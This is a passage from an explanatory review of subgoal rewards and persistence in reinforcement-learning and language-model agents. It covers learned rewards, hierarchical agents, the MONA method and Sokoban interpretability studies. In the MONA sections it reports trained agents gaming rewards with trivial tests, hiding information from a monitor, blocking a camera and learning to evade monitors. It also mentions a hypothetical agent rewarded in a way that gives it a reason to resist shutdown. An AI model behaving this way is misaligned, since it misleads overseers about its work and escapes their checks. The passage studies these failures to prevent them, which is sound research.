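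Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. For $\beta = 0.1$, their proof requires $M$ above 900 and $\varepsilon$ below 1/30. The table shows that far smaller rewards can be enough.

They identify two properties of the environment that make it so sensitive. High-reward states are hard to visit often, and some high-value states with below-average reward are easy to visit often. The chain with a way back from the landing has both properties, because the room ends the episode and the landing is always one move from the hall.

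A cancelling bonus also removes the problem here. For average reward without discounting, the bonus is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Moving to the instrumental goal earns the difference in potential once, and each later step there earns a bonus of 0 and the true reward of −1. The mistake in conflation is to reward the agent for being in a valuable state, rather than only for the change in value.

### Learning the reward from people's choices

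Designers often train a reward function on human judgments instead of writing it by hand, and Marklund and colleagues show how this can produce the same conflation. In the usual method, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. The learner assumes that the person prefers the stretch with more reward in it. If $h$ and $h'$ are the two stretches, the assumed probability of choosing $h$ is

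$$\sigma\left(\sum_{h} r(s_t) - \sum_{h'} r(s'_t)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The learner then finds the rewards that best explain the choices.

But people also think about what comes next. Someone choosing between two cars considers how well each will age. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure. Under the usual assumption, a person would be indifferent between all stretches of behaviour that don't reach the treasure, but a real person would prefer the robot to walk towards it.

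Suppose a person scores a stretch by its reward plus the value of the state where it ends, and compares two single moves from the same state. The reward at the starting state is the same for both, so the choice depends only on the difference between the values of the two next states. The learner treats this difference as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the comparisons link all the states and there are unlimited data, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant, which is the last row of the table, with $\beta = 1$. In the three-state example with $\varepsilon = 1/50$, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal for any $M$ above about 1.02. With longer stretches, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

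They support this with an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 to play Montezuma's Revenge. The agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine a therapy program in which patients with compulsive habits practise resisting a habit for a minute, then for longer. A program rewarded for each short success might keep asking for short ones, since a cured patient brings no further reward. In another imagined case, the designer wants the system to shut down, but rewarding steps towards shutdown gives it a reason to stay on.

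The proofs that the agent ends up with the worst possible average cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. They ran no experiments, so the best evidence that the effect occurs in practice is the ladder, which comes from a single game. They attribute a similar failure in another game, Private Eye, partly to a different cause, a reward for nearly catching a suspect.

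Van Roy describes a possible correction that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. The learner assumes that people score a stretch by its reward plus the value of its final state, and fits separate reward and value functions to their choices. This resembles MAXQ's two completion functions, since the agent can then maximise the reward without the anticipated value. Marklund and colleagues caution that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example a small amount of value left in the reward is enough to do harm.

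A learned reward could also measure how much better an action is than the best policy's average, instead of how good the state is. This is the cancelling bonus with the true values as potentials, so it preserves the best policy. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated that quantity. The bonus cancels exactly only when the same potential is added and subtracted, and errors in a learned reward may not cancel.

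### Subtasks that keep collecting task reward

Another way to combine the two rewards is to do it inside an option. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a subtask in which the option collects the ordinary task reward on the way and receives a stopping value at its end. The stopping value is the agent's own estimate of what the final state is worth to the task, plus a bonus for having reached the subgoal:

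$$z(s) = \hat v(s) + (\bar w - w)\,x(s)$$

Here $\hat v(s)$ is the estimated task value and $x(s)$ measures a feature of the state, such as being in a hallway. The feature's current weight in the estimate is $w$, and $\bar w$ is a higher, optimistic weight. Without the bonus, the option would learn the main task. The options in the earlier grid experiments also counted task reward along the way, but the designer set the value of every ending by hand.

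The option ends in any state where the stopping value is at least the estimated value of continuing. This resembles the interruption rule, with the bonus added to the value of reaching the subgoal.

Sutton and colleagues compare the reward-respecting subtask with one that takes the shortest path to the same place. Their first grid has two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the second room gives a reward of 1, and each step in a field between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best route goes round the field and has a value of $0.99^{17} = 0.843$. The reward-respecting option, with $\bar w = 1$ for the hallway, also goes round the field, while the shortest-path option goes through it.

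They then learned a model of where each option leads and how much task reward it collects on the way, and gave the model to a planner along with the four single moves. The planner found the best policy with either option, because its estimates contain only task reward. It was much faster with the reward-respecting option, but with the shortest-path option it was slower than with single moves alone, perhaps because each update had to consider a fifth choice that was rarely useful.

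The size of the bonus determines how much the option respects the task reward. Sutton and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. At 100 the option took the shortest path to the hallway, through the field, and at 10 its behaviour was in between. Suppose that going round takes 12 moves, while the direct route takes 8 and crosses three costly cells, on moves 3 to 5. The two routes are then worth:

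| Bonus weight | Going round | Through the field | Option's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.98 | round |
| 10 | 8.95 | 6.41 | round |
| 100 | 89.53 | 90.30 | through |

A bonus a hundred times the goal reward makes saving four moves worth more than avoiding the field. Elsewhere, even a moderate bonus can send the agent the wrong way. From a cell in the second room one move from the hallway, the goal is five moves away and worth $0.99^4 = 0.96$, but the hallway is worth 1 under the option's reward, so the option takes the agent back to the hallway. Sutton and colleagues observed this behavior near the hallway. The planner can still send the agent straight to the goal, because it doesn't count the bonus.

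The larger test used a grid with four rooms and unreliable moves, with an option for each of the four hallways. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions (which learn from a signal based on the layout of the environment) and the options that option-critic learned. Planning with single moves alone started slowly but ended slightly above the others, though Sutton and colleagues think this difference may not be significant.

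Option-critic came last even though it learns only from task reward. Its options were poor in states the trained agent rarely visited, but the planner updated states all over the grid. The comparison shows that taking the task reward into account isn't enough, and that an option also needs practice wherever the planner might use it. Both tests used small grids with hallways that the researchers chose. Sutton and colleagues call subtasks for attaining features the most novel and most unproved of their ideas.

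The option's values depend only partly on the task's reward. If someone removes the goal, the estimates $\hat v(s)$ fall to 0 with experience, but the hallway keeps its bonus weight of 1 until the agent or designer changes it, so the option still leads the agent there. The option's model then predicts no task reward at the end of the trip, so planning gives no reason to run the option.

### What each remedy guarantees

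Keeping subgoal reward separate from task reward, using bonuses that cancel out, and using reward-respecting subtasks all prevent the agent from repeatedly collecting a subgoal bonus, but they offer different guarantees and require different knowledge.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts, as in MAXQ | The parent's values contain only task reward, but the subtask may choose a bad ending | A list of subtasks and a pseudo-reward for each ending |
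| Cancelling bonus | The best policy for the task stays the best | A potential for every state, 0 at the endings |
| Reward-respecting subtask | The option weighs task reward on the way against its bonus, with no proof that it will be useful | An estimate of the task's values, a feature to aim for and a bonus in proportion to the task reward |

The cancelling bonus has the strongest guarantee and works without a hierarchy. Bad potentials can't change the best policy, although they may slow learning. However, the agent learns only a policy for the current task, not a reusable skill. Keeping subgoal reward separate from task reward suits an agent that will meet many tasks, because it can reuse subtasks such as Navigate. A reward-respecting option lies between the two. It avoids negative rewards on the way and can end in a better state when one appears, but its policy depends on the current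 task's rewards, so the agent has to relearn it when they change.

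## Language-model agents rewarded for steps

A language model can act as an agent by reading a description of its task and surroundings and writing its next action. It often receives a reward only at the end of a long task, so designers have returned to subgoals. The model can write a subgoal such as "find the apple juice" without a programmer listing the subtasks in advance. Klissarov and colleagues add that people can follow and correct an agent's reasoning at the level of subgoals.

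### A planner and an executor

*Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to play two roles, planner and executor, in a system called GLIDER. The planner reads the task and the latest observation and writes a subtask. The executor reads the subtask and chooses actions without seeing the overall task. The planner receives the task reward that arrives while the executor works. The executor receives 1 for completing the subtask and 0 otherwise, so it is a worker under reward hiding.

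Hu and colleagues' training data includes a run from ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The task was to boil apple juice.

| Subtask from the planner | What happened | Planner's reward | Executor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | The agent arrived | 0.03 | 1 |
| Prepare the tools | It picked up a thermometer and a pot | 0 | 1 |
| Find the juice | It looked in the cupboard and failed | 0 | 0 |
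| Find the juice | It found the juice in the fridge | 0.67 | 1 |
| Heat the juice on the stove | The stove was broken | 0.02 | 0 |
| None that the executor could act on | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The executor earned its full reward for three subtasks, although the juice never boiled. The planner's rewards total 0.72 out of 1, because ScienceWorld itself rewards progress. A ScienceWorld score therefore includes credit for tasks the agent began well but didn't finish. ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, rewards the agent only for finishing.

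Hu and colleagues compared GLIDER with five other methods on tasks that differed from the training tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Language model | ScienceWorld, best other method | ScienceWorld, GLIDER | ALFWorld, best other method | ALFWorld, GLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.33 | 68.34 | 64.18 | 75.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.85 | 65.14 | 71.43 | 74.83 |
| Gemma-7B | 47.84 | 58.50 | 68.66 | 70.88 |

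The gains are 11 to 16 points in ScienceWorld and 2 to 11 in ALFWorld. ALFWorld has 134 of these tasks, so the smallest gain amounts to three tasks and could be due to chance. Part of the larger gain in ScienceWorld may come from extra progress on tasks that the agent still failed. Hu and colleagues report average scores and don't count the subtasks that the executor completed in failed tasks, so we can't tell from their results. The hierarchy seems to produce most of the ScienceWorld gain with Llama-3-8B, because an agent trained the same way without it scored only 53.94.

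The executor's rewards do not depend on the task, so Hu and colleagues could reuse its skills. When they moved the agent to a new kind of task, they trained only the planner on the new rewards. But the two roles share weights, so training the planner also changes the executor. They therefore kept training the executor on its old data to preserve its skills. In a feudal system with separate networks, they could have preserved the worker's skills by freezing it.

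### Paying one agent for milestones

Other designs have no separate executor and reward a single agent for milestones within a long task. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) introduces BEACON, which uses a rule to detect visible changes in the environment. In ALFWorld, the rule returns 1 when the agent picks up an object or finishes heating it. In a simulated online shop, it returns 1 when the agent moves to a page closer to the product it has to buy. BEACON splits each run at its milestones and adds shaping rewards within each stretch. The task reward is still 1 for success and 0 for failure.

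The designer chooses these milestones, and a method that finds its own has another problem. *MileGPO* (2026) looks for states that tend to occur in successful runs, but notes that this can be a coincidence. Suppose an agent checks the kitchen clock in 50 of 100 runs, and succeeds in 30 of those and 10 of the others. If the difference arises only because every kitchen with a clock has a working stove, checking the clock doesn't help, but a bonus based on these success rates would still teach the agent to check it. The method therefore adds a step meant to separate progress from coincidence.

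*HIPIF* (2026) has separate reward signals for a bad subgoal and for poor execution of a good one. The execution signal discourages one simple form of persistence by penalizing the agent each time it repeats an action and gets the same observation under one subgoal, for example by switching on the broken stove again. *HiPER* (2026) instead has the model decide at each turn whether to keep its current subgoal, much as option-critic learns when to end an option. It separately estimates how good the switching, the subgoals and the actions were.

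BEACON and *HIPIF* each train a single model on a combination of step rewards and the final outcome. If a milestone is easy to reach and the task is hard, the model may learn to collect milestones, like the agent that kept walking back to the landing. An experimenter could check for this by counting the milestones the agent reaches in failed runs before and after training. If that number rises while the success rate stays the same, the agent has learned to reach milestones without getting better at the task. This count would be easy with BEACON's rule, which already records every milestone.

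### Keeping later rewards out of each step

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study another risk of rewarding steps, which is that an early step can corrupt how a later step earns its reward. They define multi-step reward hacking as an unwanted strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient alone.

Their method, which they developed at Google DeepMind, is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. The optimization is myopic because each step learns only from its own reward. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer, who can be a person or another model, looks ahead and judges how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step to maximise the discounted return, which includes every later reward. MONA trains step $i$ to maximise

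$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval, which must not depend on what the action led to. The overseer judges whether the plan seems good, and the agent earns nothing for a step that turns out well for reasons the overseer didn't see.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by persuading the overseer that a poor plan is good.

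### Tests that are too easy

Their main example is a programming task with two steps. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a problem and writes ten tests for it. It then writes a program, which the experimenters run on those tests. If the model has written easy tests, it can earn the same score with a bad program as with a good one.

The rewards are:

- **Tests:** A fixed copy of the same model checks each test. A test scores 1 if its input is valid and its expected answer is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. Nobody checks whether the tests cover the problem. The average counts at one tenth of the weight of the program's score.
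- **Program:** The score is the share of the model's own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

Suppose the model can either write ten varied tests and a 250-character program that passes nine of them, or write the same easy test ten times and a 100-character program that passes every copy. The table leaves out a small reward for writing the right number of tests.

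| | Varied tests | Ten copies of an easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Penalty for length | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| What ordinary training uses to judge the tests | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| What MONA uses to judge the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training rewards the model for easy tests because they make the second step easier. MONA gives easy and varied tests the same reward, since the overseer ignores coverage, so it doesn't push the model towards either.

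Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems and tested it on 500 others, with ten runs of each method and the same rewards for both. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes. On a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent's tests already contained no input longer than one word, while MONA's included whole sentences.

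After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was clearly gaming the reward. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with a list that was already in order, and it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent usually repeated one test and wrote a program that always returned the same value. It earned more training reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent saw.

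Each of the ordinary agent's steps looked successful by its own measure, because the agent's tests were correct and its programs passed them. This result is close to the missing count of milestones in failed tasks. It also shows that rewarding each step doesn't prevent gaming when later rewards still train earlier steps, as happens when a method combines milestones with the final outcome.

The setting is somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement in training. They think this affected how the model explored. They also had to choose a task in which the model could game the reward and would learn to do so under ordinary training. In an auction game left out of the main results, ordinary training never settled on the collusion they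 expected, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

In the other two main experiments, ordinary training taught one agent to hide forbidden information from a monitor and another to block a camera. MONA prevented both behaviors.

### The difference from reward hiding

Reward hiding and MONA both keep the final reward from the part of the agent that acts, the first so that a worker can learn before its manager does, and the second so that early steps don't set up a false success later. They also differ in how the part that sets or approves the steps gets its judgement.

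| Arrangement | What trains the part that acts | What guides the part that sets or approves steps |
|---|---|---|
| Feudal manager and worker | Obeying the order | Task reward |
| GLIDER | Completing the subtask | Task reward |
| MONA | Reward for the step and the overseer's approval | The overseer's own forecast |

A feudal manager would therefore learn to game the tests. If it could order its worker to write either varied or easy tests, it would earn 0.5 for varied tests and 0.9 for easy ones, based on the totals in the earlier table, and would learn to order easy tests. The worker would write them as instructed, even though its own reward includes nothing from the second step.

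MONA loses its protection in the same way if outcomes influence the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the experiment with the hidden information by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each first step and using the copy's score as the approval. The agent learned to pass the information to the frozen copy, and the gaming returned. The same concern applies to *MileGPO*, which learns which steps deserve credit from their association with the final reward.

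By the test for decoupling, the value of a MONA step depends on the overseer's opinion and not on any later task reward. Whether the agent persists with an outdated plan depends on the overseer, who judges every step and can withdraw approval as soon as the plan stops making sense. If the overseer approves a bad plan, the agent will learn to carry it out.

### Plans that the overseer can't judge

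MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game how good it was. An overseer would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

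The loss can be smaller than it first appears, because the agent doesn't have to copy the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the return that an expert would collect after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In the chain of hall, landing and room, suppose the expert always takes the side door from the hall, for a reward of 3, but would walk on to the room if it started on the landing. The approval for walking to the landing is then $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the agent goes there and earns more than the expert. If the expert would instead walk back from the landing and take the side door, the approval is only $0.9 \times 2.7 = 2.43$, so the agent takes the side door and never learns about the room. An agent trained on the task reward would find the room after enough exploration.

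Farquhar and colleagues argue that this drawback is acceptable when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want and nobody can reliably check the agent's strategy, since a strategy nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward. In the programming task, the agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose gaming they thought developers could still detect and correct. They expect detection to get harder, partly because training an agent against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor.

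A designer can also compromise between the two methods by letting each step learn from the next few rewards. In the camera experiment, a longer horizon generally made the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera.

MONA doesn't address cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Removing the incentive to cheat across several steps also doesn't guarantee that a model won't do so. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 argument that a model may learn to pursue goals of its own within a task even if its training rewards only single steps.

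### A partial replication

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the camera experiment, in which the agent has to push one box into a hole but can collect the reward twice by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Heath reran the simplest version. For the neural-network version, he analysed the original team's released results, in which the agent with ordinary training gamed the reward 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Those two figures confirm the team's report but do not test it independently.

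Heath's new experiment replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. In the original, the overseer's approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. He instead trained two simple classifiers on examples, one to predict whether the agent would behave as intended and one to predict whether it would cheat, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect approval.

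That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. As he notes, an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or start gaming the reward. Heath did not repeat the experiments with language models.

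## How far the findings carry to agents without a built-in hierarchy

Designers gave most of the agents described so far separate parts for choosing subgoals and for reaching them. Many other agents are a single network that learns from a single reward. The faults of hierarchical agents would tell us something about these flat agents if the following argument held:

1. A hierarchical agent stores values for its subgoals that contain no task reward.
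2. The agent acts on those values after the subgoals have stopped serving the task.
3. An agent trained on task reward alone comes to store similar values.
4. So an agent trained on task reward alone would also pursue subgoals for their own sake.

The weak point is the word "similar" in premise 3, because a flat agent can head for subgoals, as a hierarchical one does, without valuing them in the same way.

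### Two meanings of "goal"

"Goal" can mean a state that an agent heads for or the measure that training uses to decide which behaviour to strengthen. In the chain of hall, landing and room, the single agent and the worker both head for the landing, but training uses the task reward for the single agent and the pseudo-reward for arriving at the landing for the worker.

Any agent that walks through the landing on its way to the room heads for an intermediate state. If premise 3 means only that, it is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The conclusion requires a flat agent to value the landing apart from what comes after it.

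This is harder to check once training has stopped, because the agent's values no longer change. If someone empties the room, the frozen single agent keeps walking to it, just as the worker keeps walking to the landing. The test for decoupling relies on further learning, so it can't distinguish the two agents. An experimenter can instead change the state by bricking up the door between the landing and the room. The table applies to agents that both met bricked-up doors in training and can see from the hall whether the door is open.

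| Frozen agent | Value of walking forward, door open | Value of walking forward, door bricked up | What it does when the door is bricked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent trained on task reward | 9 | 0 | takes the side door, worth 3 |
| Worker paid for reaching the landing | 10 | 10 | walks to the landing |

An agent that never encountered a bricked-up door in training might also walk to the landing, but only because it had no chance to learn that the door matters.

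### Premise 1 depends on the design

Premise 1 holds fully only for goal-conditioned policies and purely feudal workers. In the other designs, the lower level's values include some or all of the task reward.

Even in the designs that fit the premise best, the decoupled values belong to the worker, which doesn't choose the subgoal. The argument's conclusion about what the whole agent pursues doesn't follow from the worker's values if the manager's values are accurate.

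### Premise 2 depends partly on the schedule

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied hierarchies in which the upper policy chooses a new subgoal or option every 10 steps, whatever happens in between. If a subgoal becomes pointless after step 3, the agent still pursues it for seven more steps. This delay comes from a setting in the program, not from the agent's values.

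A designer can change how often an agent reconsiders its current option without retraining anything. Liu and Jing's simulated robots reached their goals more often when they could reconsider at every step, using the same policies. Options that have collapsed to single steps can't persist for longer.

Changing the schedule doesn't change the worker's values, so the worker will still go to an outdated subgoal if the manager keeps choosing it. The fault is then in the manager's choice, which comes from outdated cached values, like the 9 in the hall. A flat agent can have the same fault. But the part of the persistence that comes from the schedule doesn't carry over, because a flat agent has no schedule for holding subgoals.

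### Why hierarchy helps

Training would be more likely to produce subgoal values in a flat network if such values made the task easier to learn. Nachum, Tang and colleagues tested something close to this. They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze or pushes blocks. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks and flat agents made almost no progress. The researchers separated four possible reasons:

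| Possible benefit of hierarchy | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| The upper policy learns from longer stretches of experience | It helps, but a flat agent gains as much by adding up reward over several steps |
| The upper policy learns about meaningful actions, such as moving to a place | Negligible effect |
| The agent explores in longer stretches | It helps, and it helps flat agents too |
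| The agent explores through meaningful actions | It helps, and it helps flat agents too |

The first two rows come from experiments with a flat "shadow" agent trained alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow agent chose single joint movements and had ordinary task values, but 30% of its training data came from the hierarchical agent. When it summed reward over three steps, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the maze. Summing reward didn't help a flat agent that had to explore by itself.

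Two methods explore without an upper policy. *Explore & Exploit* trains one flat agent on task reward and another to reach randomly drawn goals. At regular intervals it picks which agent acts, choosing the task agent 80% of the time. *Switching Ensemble* trains five flat agents on task reward and picks among them at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks.

In *Explore & Exploit*, one network has decoupled goal values, but it only gathers experience. The agent that learns the task takes its values from task reward. Nachum and colleagues also tried merging the separate networks into one that had to both reach goals and solve the task, and performance on the task consistently fell. This result gives no sign that training would favour such a mixture.

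This is indirect evidence against premise 3, since the study measured agents' performance and didn't look for subgoals inside them. It covers one kind of robot and hierarchies with a fixed schedule, and it didn't test transfer to new tasks, which Klissarov and colleagues count among the main benefits of hierarchy. A flat agent that trains on many tasks that share steps has more use for reusable subgoal values than one that trains on a single maze.

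### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Two studies from 2025 looked inside flat agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The agents were DRC networks, which have a memory and run several rounds of calculation before each move. They have no built-in hierarchy, subgoals or model of the game.

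In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the agent's plans from its internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes predicted far better than probes that saw only the board. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

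To override the agent's plans, Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short and a long route and changed the agent's internal activity so that it represented the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of the same size using untrained probes.

| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
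| Send the agent the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Push a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This resembles the misdirection test, because the agent competently carried out a worse plan that someone else had inserted. But the plan still ended at a target, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent would pursue something useless. The researchers also suppressed the short route at every step, so we don't know whether the agent would have returned to it if they had stopped.

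*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network of the same type stores its plans. Certain parts of its memory, called path channels, each represent movement in one direction. High activity at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. Erasing the memory in all 59 path channels before a move lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

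The agent therefore carries its plan from one move to the next, and conflicting paths suppress one another until one wins. A flat network can commit to a plan this way without a rule for holding subgoals. It can also drop a plan, because when a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the path and removes it. Bush and colleagues show examples of their agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, but these examples don't measure how long an outdated plan survives.

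The way the network removes paths matters for premise 3. A square in the middle of a path is highly active while the path looks usable, but loses that activity when the end is blocked, just as the landing loses its value when the door to the room is bricked up. By contrast, blocking the end would not change the value of a worker whose subgoal was that square. In this respect, the network's intermediate steps function as means.

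Taufeeque and colleagues find that the network's internal values differ from the task reward in one respect, which is that activity in the path channels doesn't reflect the length of a route. Each move lowers the reward by 0.1, so four extra moves lower it by 0.4. The network usually takes the shorter route only because paths grow a few squares at a time and the shorter one connects first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning, with a value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward.

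This is the best support here for premise 3, because an agent trained only on task reward has an internal measure that leaves out part of that reward. But the omitted part is the penalty for moving. The activity still starts from the boxes, the agent and the targets, and filling the targets is the task itself. The study gives no evidence that the network values an intermediate position once it no longer leads to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others.

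### Subgoals learned by imitation

A network can learn to represent subgoals without reward. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The experts visited coloured places in a set order, either in a grid or by controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

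In the grid, a linear probe could still read the expert's current subgoal from the network's activity, and the probe's predictions improved as the expert's moves gave more evidence. The researchers then trained a small adjustment to the network's middle layers for each subgoal, this time using labels. Switching these adjustments on in the right order let the network solve longer tasks that combined the subgoals in new ways.

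The network had learned what someone else was heading for. It was trained without any reward, so this is evidence about states and not about a measure of value. The recordings also consisted of subgoal sequences, so a network has to keep track of subgoals to predict them well, which training on task reward alone doesn't require.

A flat model can be made hierarchical after its original training. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network, without labels, to produce the adjustments and decide when to switch between them. Reinforcement learning then chose among these adjustments, treating the original network as part of the environment. This solved tasks with rare rewards on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed. The resulting agent has skills learned by imitation and a chooser trained on task reward, so the three tests apply to it as to any other hierarchical agent.

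### Wrong goals that nobody built in

A flat agent can pursue the wrong goal without having any subgoal values. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) called this problem goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend.

An agent without a built-in hierarchy can learn the wrong goal when two goals coincide throughout training. If the room with the reward always has a green door, heading for the reward and heading for green doors earn the same return, and the agent may learn either. If the reward later moves behind a blue door, an agent that learned to head for green doors will still walk efficiently to a green one. To an observer, it would look the same as a worker that had been given a useless subgoal.

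Goal misgeneralisation has a different cause and a different remedy. The agent learns only from the task reward, which didn't distinguish between the two goals during training. A few hundred episodes with blue doors would lower its value for green ones, whereas no amount of task reward would change the worker's value for its subgoal. Goal misgeneralisation therefore supports something close to the conclusion, that an agent trained on task reward may pursue a state that doesn't serve the task, but without premises 1 to 3. The remedy requires further training, so it doesn't help while the agent is frozen.

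Marklund and colleagues' argument about learned rewards, in which the training reward already treats means as ends, is another way to reach the conclusion without a hierarchy.

### Subgoals in the human brain

People also have no hierarchy designed into them. In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011) looked for signs that the brain responds to progress towards a subgoal separately from progress towards reward. Participants used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then to a house. In some trials, the package jumped to a new place before the truck arrived.

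The researchers chose many of the places the package jumped to so that the whole trip stayed the same length. For example, if the truck is 4 units from the package and the package is 6 units from the house, the trip is 10 units long. It is still 10 units long if the package jumps to a place 7 units from the truck and 3 from the house. The jump makes no difference to an agent rewarded only for the delivery, but an agent with a pseudo-reward for reaching the package should register a setback.

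| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, electrical activity at the scalp | 9 | Package jumps further from the truck | A negative wave like the one that follows disappointing outcomes |
| Brain scans (fMRI) | 30 | Package jumps further away by different amounts | More activity in the anterior cingulate cortex the bigger the setback |
| Brain scans (fMRI) | 14 | Package jumps closer to the truck | More activity in the right nucleus accumbens, but not the left |
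| Choice between two packages | 22 | Distance to the package and length of the trip | Choices followed the length of the trip |

Each brain experiment used jumps that changed neither distance as the comparison. The anterior cingulate cortex and the nucleus accumbens also respond when a reward is worse or better than expected. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that such responses also fit non-hierarchical explanations.

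The choice experiment tested whether people found reaching the package rewarding in itself. If they did, they should have preferred a nearer package even when the whole trip was no shorter, and a large enough reward would have made an 11-unit trip with a nearer package more attractive than a 10-unit trip with a further one. Trip length strongly influenced choices (average regression coefficient −7.6). The coefficient for distance to the package was −0.16, which could easily be chance. Distance to the package also made no appreciable difference when the two trips were similar in length, where even a small preference for the nearer package should have shown.

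Diuk and colleagues (2013) used fMRI with a different task, adapted from earlier reinforcement learning studies to have two levels. They reported two separable, simultaneous prediction errors, one for each level, in the ventral striatum and in the midbrain area where many dopamine neurons begin. In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) found neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that represented a subgoal the animals had defined internally.

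The human results fit premise 1 better than the conclusion. People's brains responded to a subgoal separately from the reward, but they did not give up any of the reward to reach the subgoal sooner. The experiment is a limited test of persistence. Participants could see both distances on the screen and always needed the package for the delivery, so the researchers never observed what people do when a subgoal stops being useful.

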